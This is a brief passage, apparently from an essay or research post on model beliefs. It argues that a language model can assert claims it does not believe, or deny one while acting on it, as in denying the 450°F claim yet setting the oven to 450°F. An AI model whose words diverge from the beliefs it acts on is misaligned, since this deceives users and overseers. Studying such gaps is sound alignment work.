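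A model can therefore assert a claim it doesn't believe, at least when it has some use for both assertion and belief. It could also deny a claim it does believe. For example, a model trained on debunkings of the 450°F claim might learn to deny it in every answer and still set the oven to 450°F.
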